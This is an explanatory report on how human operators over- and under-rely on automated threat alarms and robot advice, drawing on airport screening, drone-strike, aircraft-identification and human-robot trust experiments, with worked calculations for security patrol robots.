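An alarm can also do harm by drawing attention to the wrong place. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 screeners who used a detector designed only for explosives. For some screeners, the detector sometimes framed a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or a knife elsewhere. Their miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher than that of screeners whose false alarms all occurred on harmless bags. They recognised most of the misplaced frames as wrong, so blind trust in the detector can't explain the result. They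 may have stopped searching after checking the framed object. A patrol robot could cause the same error if it followed a man with a suspicious rucksack and its operator failed to notice his companion trying a door.

In that experiment, screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs using a detector with the same 75% hit rate as the one in 2022. The bombs were not hidden in electronics, and 60% of the alarms were real instead of 26%. Either difference could have helped the screeners. Together, the three experiments suggest that screeners override correct alarms mainly when most alarms are false and they cannot easily judge the object for themselves.

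Both conditions are likely to be worse at real checkpoints. The figures for 2020 imply that about one image in eleven contained an explosive. At a real checkpoint the share is about 1% to 2%, according to CASRA, and nearly all of those explosives are fakes that airports use to test their staff. At that rate, only 4% to 8% of the standard detector's alarms would be correct. If compliance still depended on the share of alarms that were correct, screeners would ignore most alarms. Many airports avoid the problem by searching every flagged bag, whatever the screener thinks of the image.

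### Why people miss rare threats

Threats are also harder to find when they are rare, even for someone searching for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching for rare targets performed "disturbingly" badly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial baggage task rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, and that trained security officers are also affected. The share in real baggage checks is well below 1%, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

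People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they sensibly demand more evidence before reporting one, which also reduces false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. Lowering their threshold for reporting a threat would not help them recognise one they never looked at.

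Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that misses of rare targets are easy to reduce. They argued that people get used to answering "nothing there" quickly and often realise their mistake a moment too late, so letting them correct an answer removes many misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only one helped. It inserted bursts of frequent targets and told people whether they had answered correctly, but it also raised false alarms. Haste probably explains only some misses, since slowing people down did not solve the problem.

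The effect seems to depend on how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Even so, an operator who spots trespassers every night may not be practised at spotting a man with a gun.

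A robot's alarms reduce the problem by picking out a small group in which threats are more common, but at the stadium only one alarm in 223 is for a real threat. The operator in the earlier example confirmed 90% of true alarms. If the rarity of threats raised her miss rate from 10% to 40%, she would confirm between five and six of the nine threats that the robot found. Airports try to keep screeners alert by inserting fake threats into the images they check, but this is harder to do with live video of a car park.

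### Yes-or-no and graded alarms

A yes-or-no alarm gives the operator the same signal whether a person scores just above the detector's threshold or far above it. A graded alarm shows the difference, for example by using amber for a possible threat and red for a more likely one.

Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, compared yes-or-no alarms with graded ones. People supervised simulated drones with the help of a threat detector and reported their trust as the mission went on. The researchers concluded that graded alarms, which give more information, may reduce the cry-wolf effect. This conclusion is about trust, though, and the airport results show that trust can be only weakly related to how people respond to an alarm.

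In principle, the stadium robot's operators could benefit from having two levels of alarm. Suppose the robot shows red for anyone above its high threshold and amber for anyone between the middle and high thresholds. Over the season, it would show red about 106 times, 6 of them for real threats, and amber about 1,900 times, 3 of them for real threats. A red alarm would be about 35 times as likely to be real as an amber one. The operator could send a guard to every red alarm and watch a few seconds of video for each amber one.

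Under this scheme, the operator might stop looking at amber alarms altogether, since only about one in 630 would be real, and a third of the threats the robot found would then go unchecked. The labels could also mislead her, because a red alarm marked "probable threat" would be wrong about 94% of the time. The label would have to reflect the odds of a real threat at that stadium, not just the robot's score.

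Another approach is to tell operators how accurate the detector is. In the 2022 and 2025 airport experiments, screeners learned the detector's hit and false-alarm rates before they started, and practised with feedback on each answer. In 2022 they still overrode about half of the correct alarms. Since every aided screener received the information, the results don't show whether they would have done worse without it. Knowing what share of alarms at their own site are real might help operators more than knowing hit and false-alarm rates.

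### When ignoring an alarm is sensible

An operator can't know in advance which alarms are right, so she will sometimes dismiss a real threat even if she works sensibly. Such a dismissal counts as under-reliance. Whether she should have checked further depends on how likely a threat still was after she had looked.

By this standard, the screeners in the 2022 experiment were too quick to override alarms. Each saw 12 true alarms and 34 false ones. With devices in bags, a typical screener dismissed six or seven of the true alarms and about 31 of the false ones, so about one in six dismissed alarms was for a bomb. Searching those bags would have been worthwhile even if missing a bomb were only five times as bad as searching a bag unnecessarily.

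Real bombs are far rarer. If one bag in 10 million contained a bomb, about one in 2 million dismissed alarms would be for a bomb, assuming the same detector and screeners. At five minutes a search, staff would spend about 19 years searching harmless bags for each bomb they found. The searches could still be worth it, because a bomb on an aircraft can kill hundreds of people.

Huegli and colleagues likewise recommend searching every flagged bag, though their main concern is whether airports can manage it. CASRA considers searching 20% of bags impractical, but searching 5% feasible without extra staff. With fewer false alarms, screeners would believe more of the alarms and airports could check them all.

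For minor offences, sending a guard to every alert is not always worth it. If one in 20 smoking alerts is real and the operator can't tell from the video which one, she could reasonably stop sending guards.

If an operator can't tell the alerts apart, any reason to check one is an equally good reason to check the rest, as long as guards are available. So if 5% of the alerts are real, she shouldn't send a guard to a random 5% of them. Yet psychologists have often found that people respond to about the same share of alarms as are real, a habit they call probability matching.

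Better still, her employer could switch off the smoking alerts or raise their threshold. Otherwise she gets used to closing alerts from this robot, and may close one about a weapon just as quickly. Dixon and colleagues suspected something similar when their students seemed to treat an aid that made one kind of error as unreliable in general. If the robot can detect several kinds of event, the operator needs to know how often each kind of alert is right.

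People can also be too slow to stop relying on a bad detector. Meyer's students never entirely stopped responding to uninformative warnings. A security firm can't assume that its operators will find the right level of compliance through experience, and most will encounter too few real threats to learn from.

### From an X-ray machine to a moving robot

Airport detectors are easier to supervise than patrol robots, mainly because an X-ray detector that raises no alarm has at least examined the bag. A patrol robot may raise no alarm because the burglar is behind a van, on another floor or somewhere the robot passed ten minutes earlier. An operator can reasonably rely on the absence of an alarm only for places the robot has recently seen well, so she needs a record of where it has been and what its cameras could see.

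A moving robot's accuracy also varies more than an X-ray machine's. The machine scans every bag in the same closed tunnel, whereas the robot's view changes with distance, darkness, rain and obstacles. An operator who has learned to ignore the robot's alarms in a badly lit corner may keep ignoring them in a bright entrance hall, where they are much more reliable.

Alarms about people are also harder to check than alarms about bags. A suspicious bag stays where it is until someone opens it and finds out whether the alarm was right, but a suspicious man can walk away. An operator who dismissed the alert about him may remember it as another false alarm, and her opinion of the robot could then get worse even if its alarms were accurate.

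A robot's mobility gives its operator one advantage over the screeners, who had two fixed X-ray views of each bag. The operator can send the robot closer or round to the other side, which may show whether an alarm raised from a bad angle was correct. This takes time, and the robot's approach may change what the person being observed does.

Experiments with simulated drones are a little closer to this situation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eye movements while an unreliable aid monitored the drone's instruments. According to a summary by Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes to the instruments and away from their other tasks, although the study was too small to be conclusive. Those alarms concerned the condition of the aircraft, not people on the ground. In a related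 simulation, an unreliable aid helped pilots with a difficult search for targets, and its false alarms disrupted their other work at least as much as its misses did. An operator watching several robots could likewise overlook what the others show her while she checks a false alarm from one of them.

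## Changing one's mind when a robot disagrees about a threat

Airport screeners often trusted their own judgement of a bag over the detector's result. In a simulated drone mission, however, people usually changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them about whether a target was an enemy, even though the robot's verdicts were random.

### The drone mission

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments with the same task. Participants took charge of an armed drone that flew itself to 12 destinations, some occupied by enemies and others by civilians. At each destination:

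1. Eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flashed up one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a tick, meaning enemies, and four carried a tilde, meaning civilian allies.
2. One of the eight photographs reappeared without its symbol. The participant judged whether it had shown enemies or allies, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The robot gave its verdict. It agreed with the participant at half of the destinations and disagreed at the other half, in a fixed order, whatever the right answer was.
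4. The participant judged the photograph again and gave a new confidence rating.
5. The robot commented on this second judgement, and objected again if the participant had held firm. The participant then fired a missile or withdrew.

Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Before the mission, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They explained that enemies who were spared would go on to kill civilians. The robot introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, and told participants that the decisions were theirs.

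The first experiment tested 135 students in a laboratory, and the second tested 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First judgements that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgements reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Judgements reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Second judgements that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
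| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first judgement when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reports that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the figure is a share of judgements, and most participants could have reversed some and kept others. The fall in accuracy also applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. If first judgements were equally accurate in the other trials, the robot's advice, which contained no information, still reduced accuracy over the whole mission substantially, from 72% to about 63% for the students and from 65% to about 53% for the online group.

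### What made people give way

Many operators see their patrol robots only on a screen, so it matters whether a robot's physical presence adds to its influence. Half of the students sat two metres from a human-shaped robot 1.75 metres tall, which turned towards the photographs as if it were looking at them. The other half saw the same robot projected on a wall. The researchers found no difference in how often the two groups reversed their judgements, but with only about 67 students in each group, the study could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

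The online experiment varied how humanlike the robot was. One version had a face, gestures and conversational speech. Another was a box with cameras that spoke the same lines. The third was the same box, but after explaining the task it displayed its verdicts only as text. People reversed 67.9% of their judgements when the humanlike robot disagreed, 68.9% when the talking box did and 65.1% when the text version did. The text version is the closest to an alert on an operator's screen, and it was nearly as persuasive as the others. Security firms therefore have little reason to expect that a plainer robot would make operators more independent.

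Initial confidence made more difference. Students who kept their judgement when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed their minds. The online figures were almost the same, at 67 and 50. People who changed their minds also remained unsure. The students' average confidence was 48 after switching to the robot's answer, about the same as before.

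When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments. This increase was unjustified, since the robot would have agreed just as often with a wrong answer. The added confidence could also mislead a supervisor. If an operator says she is "fairly sure" a man is armed, the supervisor may not realise that much of her certainty came from the robot, and might then treat the operator and the robot as two independent sources.

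People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. The online participants also rated how good they and the robot were at this task, on a scale where 2 meant bad, 3 fair and 4 good. They gave the robot 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not merely to conform. This is plausible, but participants gave the ratings after the mission. Someone who had just deferred to a robot several times might rate it highly to make sense of having done so.

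In both experiments, participants were more willing to give up a first judgement of "enemy" than one of "ally", with odds of reversal about 1.6 times as high in the researchers' statistical models. So the robot could talk people out of an attack more easily than into one. The same might not be true of a security operator, because sending a guard to look at someone is much easier to undo than firing a missile.

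### Which judgements people gave up

When the robot disagreed with a participant, exactly one of them was right, so a perfectly selective participant would have reversed all their wrong judgements and no others. The paper doesn't give separate reversal rates for right and wrong judgements, but readers can estimate them from the published figures.

Take 1,000 trials in which the robot disagreed with a student, and assume that first judgements in these trials were as accurate as average. Then 721 were right and 279 were wrong. Students reversed 583 of them and ended with 538 right answers. If x is the number of right judgements they reversed, their right answers at the end are the 721 − x that they kept and the 583 − x wrong ones that they corrected:

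(721 − x) + (583 − x) = 538

This gives x = 383, so the students reversed about 53% of their right judgements (383 of 721) and 72% of their wrong ones (200 of 279). They had some sense of when they were wrong, but because they started out right much more often, they changed 383 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 200. By the stricter measures that compare first and second judgements, their over-reliance was 53% and their under-reliance was 28%.

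The same calculation suggests that the online group reversed 70% of their right judgements and only 62% of their wrong ones, which would be worse than choosing at random which to reverse. But Holbrook and colleagues state that people in both experiments were less likely to reverse a right judgement. In their statistical models, the odds of reversal were a little over twice as high for wrong judgements as for right ones in both experiments. The estimates for the students fit that ratio closely, but those for the online group contradict it.

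The figures can be reconciled only if the online group's first judgements were much more accurate when the robot disagreed than when it agreed, which is very unlikely. For the group to have reversed right judgements less often than wrong ones, more than about 75% of their first judgements must have been right when the robot disagreed. The average over all trials was 65%, so only about 55% could have been right when it agreed. The robot's verdicts did not depend on accuracy, so a 20-point gap over some 2,500 disagreements would have to be due to chance.

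Alternatively, the reported accuracy of 41.3% may be wrong. If people reversed 67.3% of judgements and were as selective as the model implies, their accuracy after disagreement would have been a little over 50%. The article doesn't settle the matter, but a recount of the researchers' public data could. Until then, the students' results are a better guide to how much accuracy people lost. The finding that the online group usually changed their minds doesn't depend on the 41.3% figure.

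### Was it unreasonable to defer?

Holbrook and colleagues describe their participants as "dramatically disposed to overtrust" unreliable AI. The participants certainly relied on the robot too much, but whether that was unreasonable depends on what they knew. They had fairly good reasons to think the robot was better at the task than they were.

The task was to remember which of two simple symbols had appeared on a photograph for two-thirds of a second. This is hard for a person but should be easy for a computer with a camera. The robot said it was fallible, but most people would take that to mean it made occasional mistakes, not that it was guessing. The students had also seen it agree with them in a practice trial.

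The researchers suggest that people might have noticed something was wrong with a robot that disagreed with them half the time. But this frequent disagreement was ambiguous. If a person is right with probability q and the robot with probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

The probability that the participant and the robot agree is one half if either of them is guessing. A participant who noticed that they agreed only half the time could infer that one of them was probably guessing, but not which. Since she found the task difficult and felt unsure, she might well conclude that it was her.

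Twelve trials without feedback are too few to show that a robot is a bad adviser, even to someone who knows she is right 72% of the time. A robot that guesses is only about twice as likely to agree with her in exactly six of the 12 trials as a robot that is right 90% of the time.

The same tendency to defer would have improved people's accuracy if the robot had been right more than about 66% of the time. If it had been right 90% of the time, and the students had reversed right and wrong judgements at the same rates as before, their accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 86%. The experiment did not include a robot this accurate, so we don't know whether people would have deferred more to a good robot than to a bad one.

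The reversal rates are a poor estimate of how often a working operator would change their mind. None of the participants had relevant training, and the researchers state that the task bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets. When the robot disagreed, participants could not check the symbol again because it was no longer in the photograph. A security operator can usually replay the video or move the robot closer.

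Enemies were also as common as allies in the drone experiments. At the stadium gate described earlier, nearly all alarms are false, and an operator working alone would correctly judge about 1,900 of the season's roughly 2,000 false alarms to be harmless. If she reversed 58% of those judgements because the robot disagreed, she would send guards to about 1,100 more innocent people. The guards would soon tell her that something was wrong, but the experiments could not show how operators change their trust after such feedback.

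The lack of feedback is realistic for dismissed suspicions, though, since an operator may never learn whether those were right.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is unwarranted rejection of it. Both have contributed to deaths in military threat identification. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and friend-or-foe systems of Patriot missiles played a part in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the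 crew rejected its output.

Horowitz and Kahn studied how people use advice when identifying military aircraft, with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more rounds, each time taking seven or ten seconds to make a first judgement of a partly hidden aircraft. Most then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Whether the advice was right or wrong was random.

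People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it can't be compared directly with the rates in the drone experiments. Since the advice was random, it should have contradicted the first judgement about half the time. People therefore changed their answer in at most about 46% of disagreements, compared with 58% and 67% in the drone mission. One possible reason is that they could check the advice against visible features of the aircraft, at least in the easier rounds. Skill at the task doesn't explain the difference, since they got only 53% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing.

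People who had done well in practice changed their minds less often. With AI advice, those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Like the confidence ratings in the drone mission, this suggests that people weigh an adviser against their own apparent ability.

The researchers scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. In the paper's best-known finding, the estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. In their view, beginners are wary of AI, people with slight knowledge rely on it too much,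 and the most knowledgeable rely on it about the right amount.

A security firm shouldn't conclude from the curve alone that a short course on AI would make operators worse. The curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, and its top rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 or so answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The paper also has some evidence that knowledge improved people's choices. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using advice rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

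### Soldiers, police and guards

Members of the public may differ from people who identify threats for a living. In the closest test so far, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same aircraft task in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice by looking, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate (44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public).

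The figures of 44% and 45% may be far too high as measures of under-reliance, because they appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, which would give about 1,560 rounds with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The paper's totals are close to these, at 1,592 and 516, so they seem to cover all rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed. The paper counts advice as followed only if someone switched to it, so a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer seems to have counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, the figures do not show that soldiers ignore good advice.

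The difference in over-reliance is better supported. In rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and accuracy during practice, which was much higher among the cadets (77% compared with 52%).

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the result, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets all attended West Point, an American academy that selects its students, whereas the public came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. An experiment that randomly assigned cadets to training would provide much better evidence.

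The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public sample. The researchers see this as a sign of good calibration, which it would be if descriptions of testing were reliable. In the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets had no good reason to rely on it. Operators of security robots could make the same mistake with a manufacturer's claims.

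Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied military cadets who knew their adviser much better. The 62 American cadets had spent three months in command-and-control exercises with a robot or human assistant that helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. They then faced an imaginary war dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After they chose, they received written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. About half changed their choice, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then advised them to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their first choice.

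The choice was a moral trade-off with no agreed right answer, so the changes can't count as over-reliance. The study also had no group that chose repeatedly without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway when asked again. But it suggests that people can still be swayed by a robot's advice after months of working with it.

The drone experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so people may have given way to the robot simply because a partner disagreed with them. The cadets responded almost identically to robots and humans. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but preferred an AI to a human who was still in training. Neither result suggests that robots are especially persuasive.

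Apparently no one has run a comparable experiment with police officers or security guards. Holbrook and colleagues call for tests with military, police and emergency medical personnel. Such people may have better judgement than students and more confidence in it, which should make them harder to sway. But their organisations may blame them more for ignoring an alarm than for following a false one.

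### Recording the operator's view first

The drone and aircraft experiments recorded a first judgement, so researchers could count changes of mind directly. The effect of advice is harder to estimate without a first judgement. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people online whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, and showed advice, half of it wrong, beside each face from the start. People's answers matched the advice 76% of the time when it was right and 43% of the time when it was wrong.

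Some of that 43% would have been mistakes anyway. In an earlier study without advice, people classified such faces correctly 67% of the time, so they would have agreed with about 33% of the wrong advice by accident. The wrong advice seems to have misled people in about 10% of cases. The right advice helped by about the same amount, and overall accuracy was 66%, almost the same as without advice. The 10% estimate depends on comparing two different groups of people.

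However, recording a first judgement does not stop people from abandoning it. Everyone in the drone mission recorded a first judgement and a confidence rating, but they still reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed. A security firm that asked operators for their opinion first and then let them revise it freely might get the same result, so the benefit of asking depends on what the firm does with the first answer.

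One use of the operator's first judgement, mentioned earlier, is to combine it with the robot's verdict by a fixed rule. Suppose that threats and harmless cases are equally common, as in the drone mission, and that the operator and robot make independent errors. If she is right 72% of the time and the robot 90%, she is right in only about 22% of their disagreements, and the rule should favour the robot. If the robot is right 50% of the time, she is right in 72% of disagreements, and the rule should ignore the robot. At a real site, the rule must also allow for how rare threats are. Setting it sensibly requires knowing how accurate both the operator and the robot are at that site. The operator's accuracy can be measured by comparing her recorded first judgements with the truth in cases where it becomes known.

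The operator's confidence should also count, since people in the drone mission were more confident in the judgements they kept. But the system needs to record her confidence before she hears the robot's verdict, because afterwards it partly reflects whether the robot agreed with her.

Holbrook and colleagues also suggest requiring operators to think for a period before the AI's recommendation appears, or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but the task was planning healthy meals. Either measure could work for a guard checking a parked van, but even a ten-second wait could be harmful if a man with a knife is approaching a crowd.

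Patrol robots add a further difficulty because the operator often looks at a scene only after the robot has flagged it. Even a hint of a machine's judgement can influence where an expert looks. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled a computer's ranked list of possible fingerprint matches, and examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top.

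The firm could partly hide the robot's judgement by playing the video before showing the label, and by mixing in clips that the robot had not flagged. If half the clips were unflagged, seeing a clip would tell the operator less about whether the robot had flagged it. However, the operator would have to watch twice as many clips, and the firm would have to skip the procedure for urgent alarms.

Disagreements could also go to a second person who knows neither the robot's verdict nor the operator's. At the stadium, the operator would dismiss about 1,900 false alarms and one real one over the season. A colleague who spent ten seconds on each of these clips would need a little over five hours to review them all. If the colleague was as good as the operator and was not misled by the same things, they would have a 90% chance of recognising the real threat. They would also wrongly confirm about 95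 of the false alarms.

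## How trust grows and falls as a mission goes on

People in the drone experiments never learned whether the robot had been right, so they had little basis for trusting it more or less as the mission went on. A research group at the University of Michigan runs a simulated search in which people find out after every building whether the robot was right, so the researchers can track how trust changes from one piece of advice to the next.

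### Searching a town with a robot's advice

The participant plays a soldier who searches 40 buildings for gunmen. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe what happens at each one:

1. A drone scans the building and reports the chance that a gunman is inside.
2. The screen shows how long a search takes on average with and without an armoured robot for protection.
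3. A software adviser, which the researchers also call a robot, recommends using the armoured robot or going in without it.
4. The participant decides, enters, and finds out whether there was a gunman.
5. The mission clock stops while the participant rates their trust in the adviser on a slider from 0 to 100.

Deploying the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, and a participant who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. Participants have 25 minutes for the whole search, and protecting every building would take ten of them. They must therefore trade time against injury. They have no rule for how much time avoiding an injury is worth, so two sensible people could disagree about whether to deploy the robot at a building with a 30% chance of a gunman.

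The adviser also has some information about the buildings that the participant lacks, so its advice is worth considering. Gunmen are in 23 of the 40 buildings, so threats are far more common than at any site a security robot patrols. All the participants in these experiments were Michigan students.

### A running count of good and bad advice

The group models trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Roughly speaking, a measures the person's good experiences with the robot and b the bad ones. The average level of trust is

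a / (a + b)

Good advice adds a fixed amount to a, and bad advice adds a fixed amount to b. The amount added to b is usually larger, because failures tend to affect trust more than successes do.

Suppose an operator starts with a = 4 and b = 2, so her trust is 4/6, or 0.67. One success adds 1 to a and raises her trust to 5/7, or 0.71. One failure then adds 3 to b and cuts it to 5/10, or 0.50. Seven more successes raise it to 12/17, still just below 5/7, so she needs eight to regain the trust she lost.

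In general, the number of successes needed to make up for one failure is

(a / b) × (failure weight / success weight)

where a and b are the values just before the failure. Here that is 5/2 × 3, or 7.5. An operator whose trust was 0.5 would need only 3 successes, but one whose trust was 0.9 would need 27. The length of her experience makes no difference to this number, although it does affect how far she falls. With a = 50 and b = 20, the same failure would reduce her trust only from 0.71 to 0.68.

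The weights of 1 and 3 are invented for this example. In their simulations, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021, *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*) assumed weights of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure rather than fitting them to anyone's ratings. The group's human experiments used starting values and weights specific to each participant, but the published results do not list them, so there is no standard figure for how many successes it takes to repair trust after a failure. An earlier experiment by the group found three distinct patterns of trust change, which suggests that an average would describe many people badly.

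The model also implies that a person who weighs failures more heavily than successes will never fully trust a good robot. If the robot is right 90% of the time and the person gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, trust settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, however long the mission lasts. This would be poor calibration if a trust rating of 75 meant the person expected the robot to be right 75% of the time, but it may not mean that, since people use the slider to rate trust rather than accuracy.

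A single number for trust also can't represent the very different expectations an operator should have of a robot's alarms and its silence, as in the stadium example.

### When failures occur

In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures affects an operator's trust during a mission but not at the end. An operator who starts at 0.67 and experiences nine successes and one failure finishes at 13/18, or 0.72, whenever the failure occurs. If the failure comes first, her trust drops to 0.44 and averages 0.61 over the ten decisions. If it comes last, her trust climbs to 0.87 before dropping, and averages 0.80. She would therefore be less inclined to follow the robot for most of a mission that began badly, even though a questionnaire at the end would give the same score in both cases.

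Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people operate a robot in difficult scenarios that forced them to use its automation, and varied when the automation became unreliable. The drops in reliability affected how much people trusted the robot, how often and when they switched between its modes, and how well they thought they had performed. When the researchers looked for what best predicted trust, they found that people tied it more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

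That last result is a problem for any model that calculates trust only from the robot's record. An operator might come to dislike a robot after mishandling a good alert, or still think highly of it after handling a bad one well. Another model, OPTIMo, takes some account of what the person does. It estimates a supervisor's trust from the robot's failures and how often the supervisor intervenes, according to *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020). A system could use such estimates without interrupting the operator for a rating after every event.

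A robot can regain an operator's trust by continuing to give good advice, but this is slow. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues mention that researchers have also tried apologies, excuses and explanations after a robot fails. These could help if technicians have since fixed the cause of the failure, because the robot's old record would then be a poor guide to its future performance. If nothing has changed, an effective apology would only make the operator trust the robot more than its record justifies. The survey's general advice is to calibrate trust rather than maximise it.

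### Adapting the robot to a person's priorities

In the town search, a robot can estimate the danger correctly and still give advice that the participant thinks is bad. A robot that gives the most weight to saving time will recommend going in unprotected where a cautious person would want protection. The Michigan group therefore tested whether a robot should learn and adopt the person's priorities.

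The robot learns from the person's choices how much weight she puts on health relative to time. It starts with a probability for each possible weight. If she uses the armoured robot in a building with a low chance of a gunman, the robot raises the probability that she cares a lot about health. It learns less from a choice that follows its own advice, especially if she trusts it, because she may simply have done as it suggested.

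The group first tried this on simulated people who obeyed the trust model. In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, using the armoured robot and suffering an injury each cost 10 points, multiplied by the weights on time and health. For someone who puts a weight w on health and 1 − w on time, protection is worthwhile if the chance of a gunman is greater than

(1 − w) / w

If w is 0.8, protection is worth the time whenever the chance of a threat is above 25%. If w is 0.5, protection is never worth the time, so a cautious person will often regret following the advice of a robot with equal weights.

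When 70% of the buildings held gunmen, such mismatches destroyed the simulated people's trust, but they made little difference when only 30% did. An adapting robot kept trust high at both levels of danger. However, trust could be very low even when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. The robot chose its advice according to the average result it expected, while the simulated person judged each recommendation by what was actually in the building. In a fairly safe town, a cautious robot recommends protection at many buildings that turn out to be empty, and each of these recommendations lowers the person's trust.

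Security operators could make the same mistake. Sending a guard to check a possible break-in may be sensible even if there is only a 5% chance that it is real, but the guard will find nothing 19 times out of 20. If the operator treats each of those visits as a failure, she will lose trust in a robot that is doing what she wanted. She would do better to judge the alerts as a group, by asking whether one in 20 was real and whether that justified the visits.

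The experiments with people compared three robots. One assumed that the participant shared its priorities. Another learned the participant's priorities and used them to predict the participant's trust and behaviour, but still acted on its own priorities. The third learned the participant's priorities and adopted them. Every participant completed one mission of 40 buildings with each robot, in varying order.

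In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), 12 engineering students trusted the adapting robot most and agreed with it most often. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) then reported two larger experiments. The robot started with no estimate of what people cared about in the experiment with 24 students, but with a good estimate, based on earlier data from similar students, in the one with 30 others. The performance score combines the health and time left at the end, weighted by the priorities each participant had stated beforehand.

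| Robot's starting estimate | Robot | Average trust | Advice followed, out of 40 | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (24 students) | Does not learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| None (24 students) | Learns but does not adapt | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| None (24 students) | Adapts | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |
| Good (30 students) | Does not learn | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
| Good (30 students) | Learns but does not adapt | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
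| Good (30 students) | Adapts | 0.72 | 36.0 | 55.8 |

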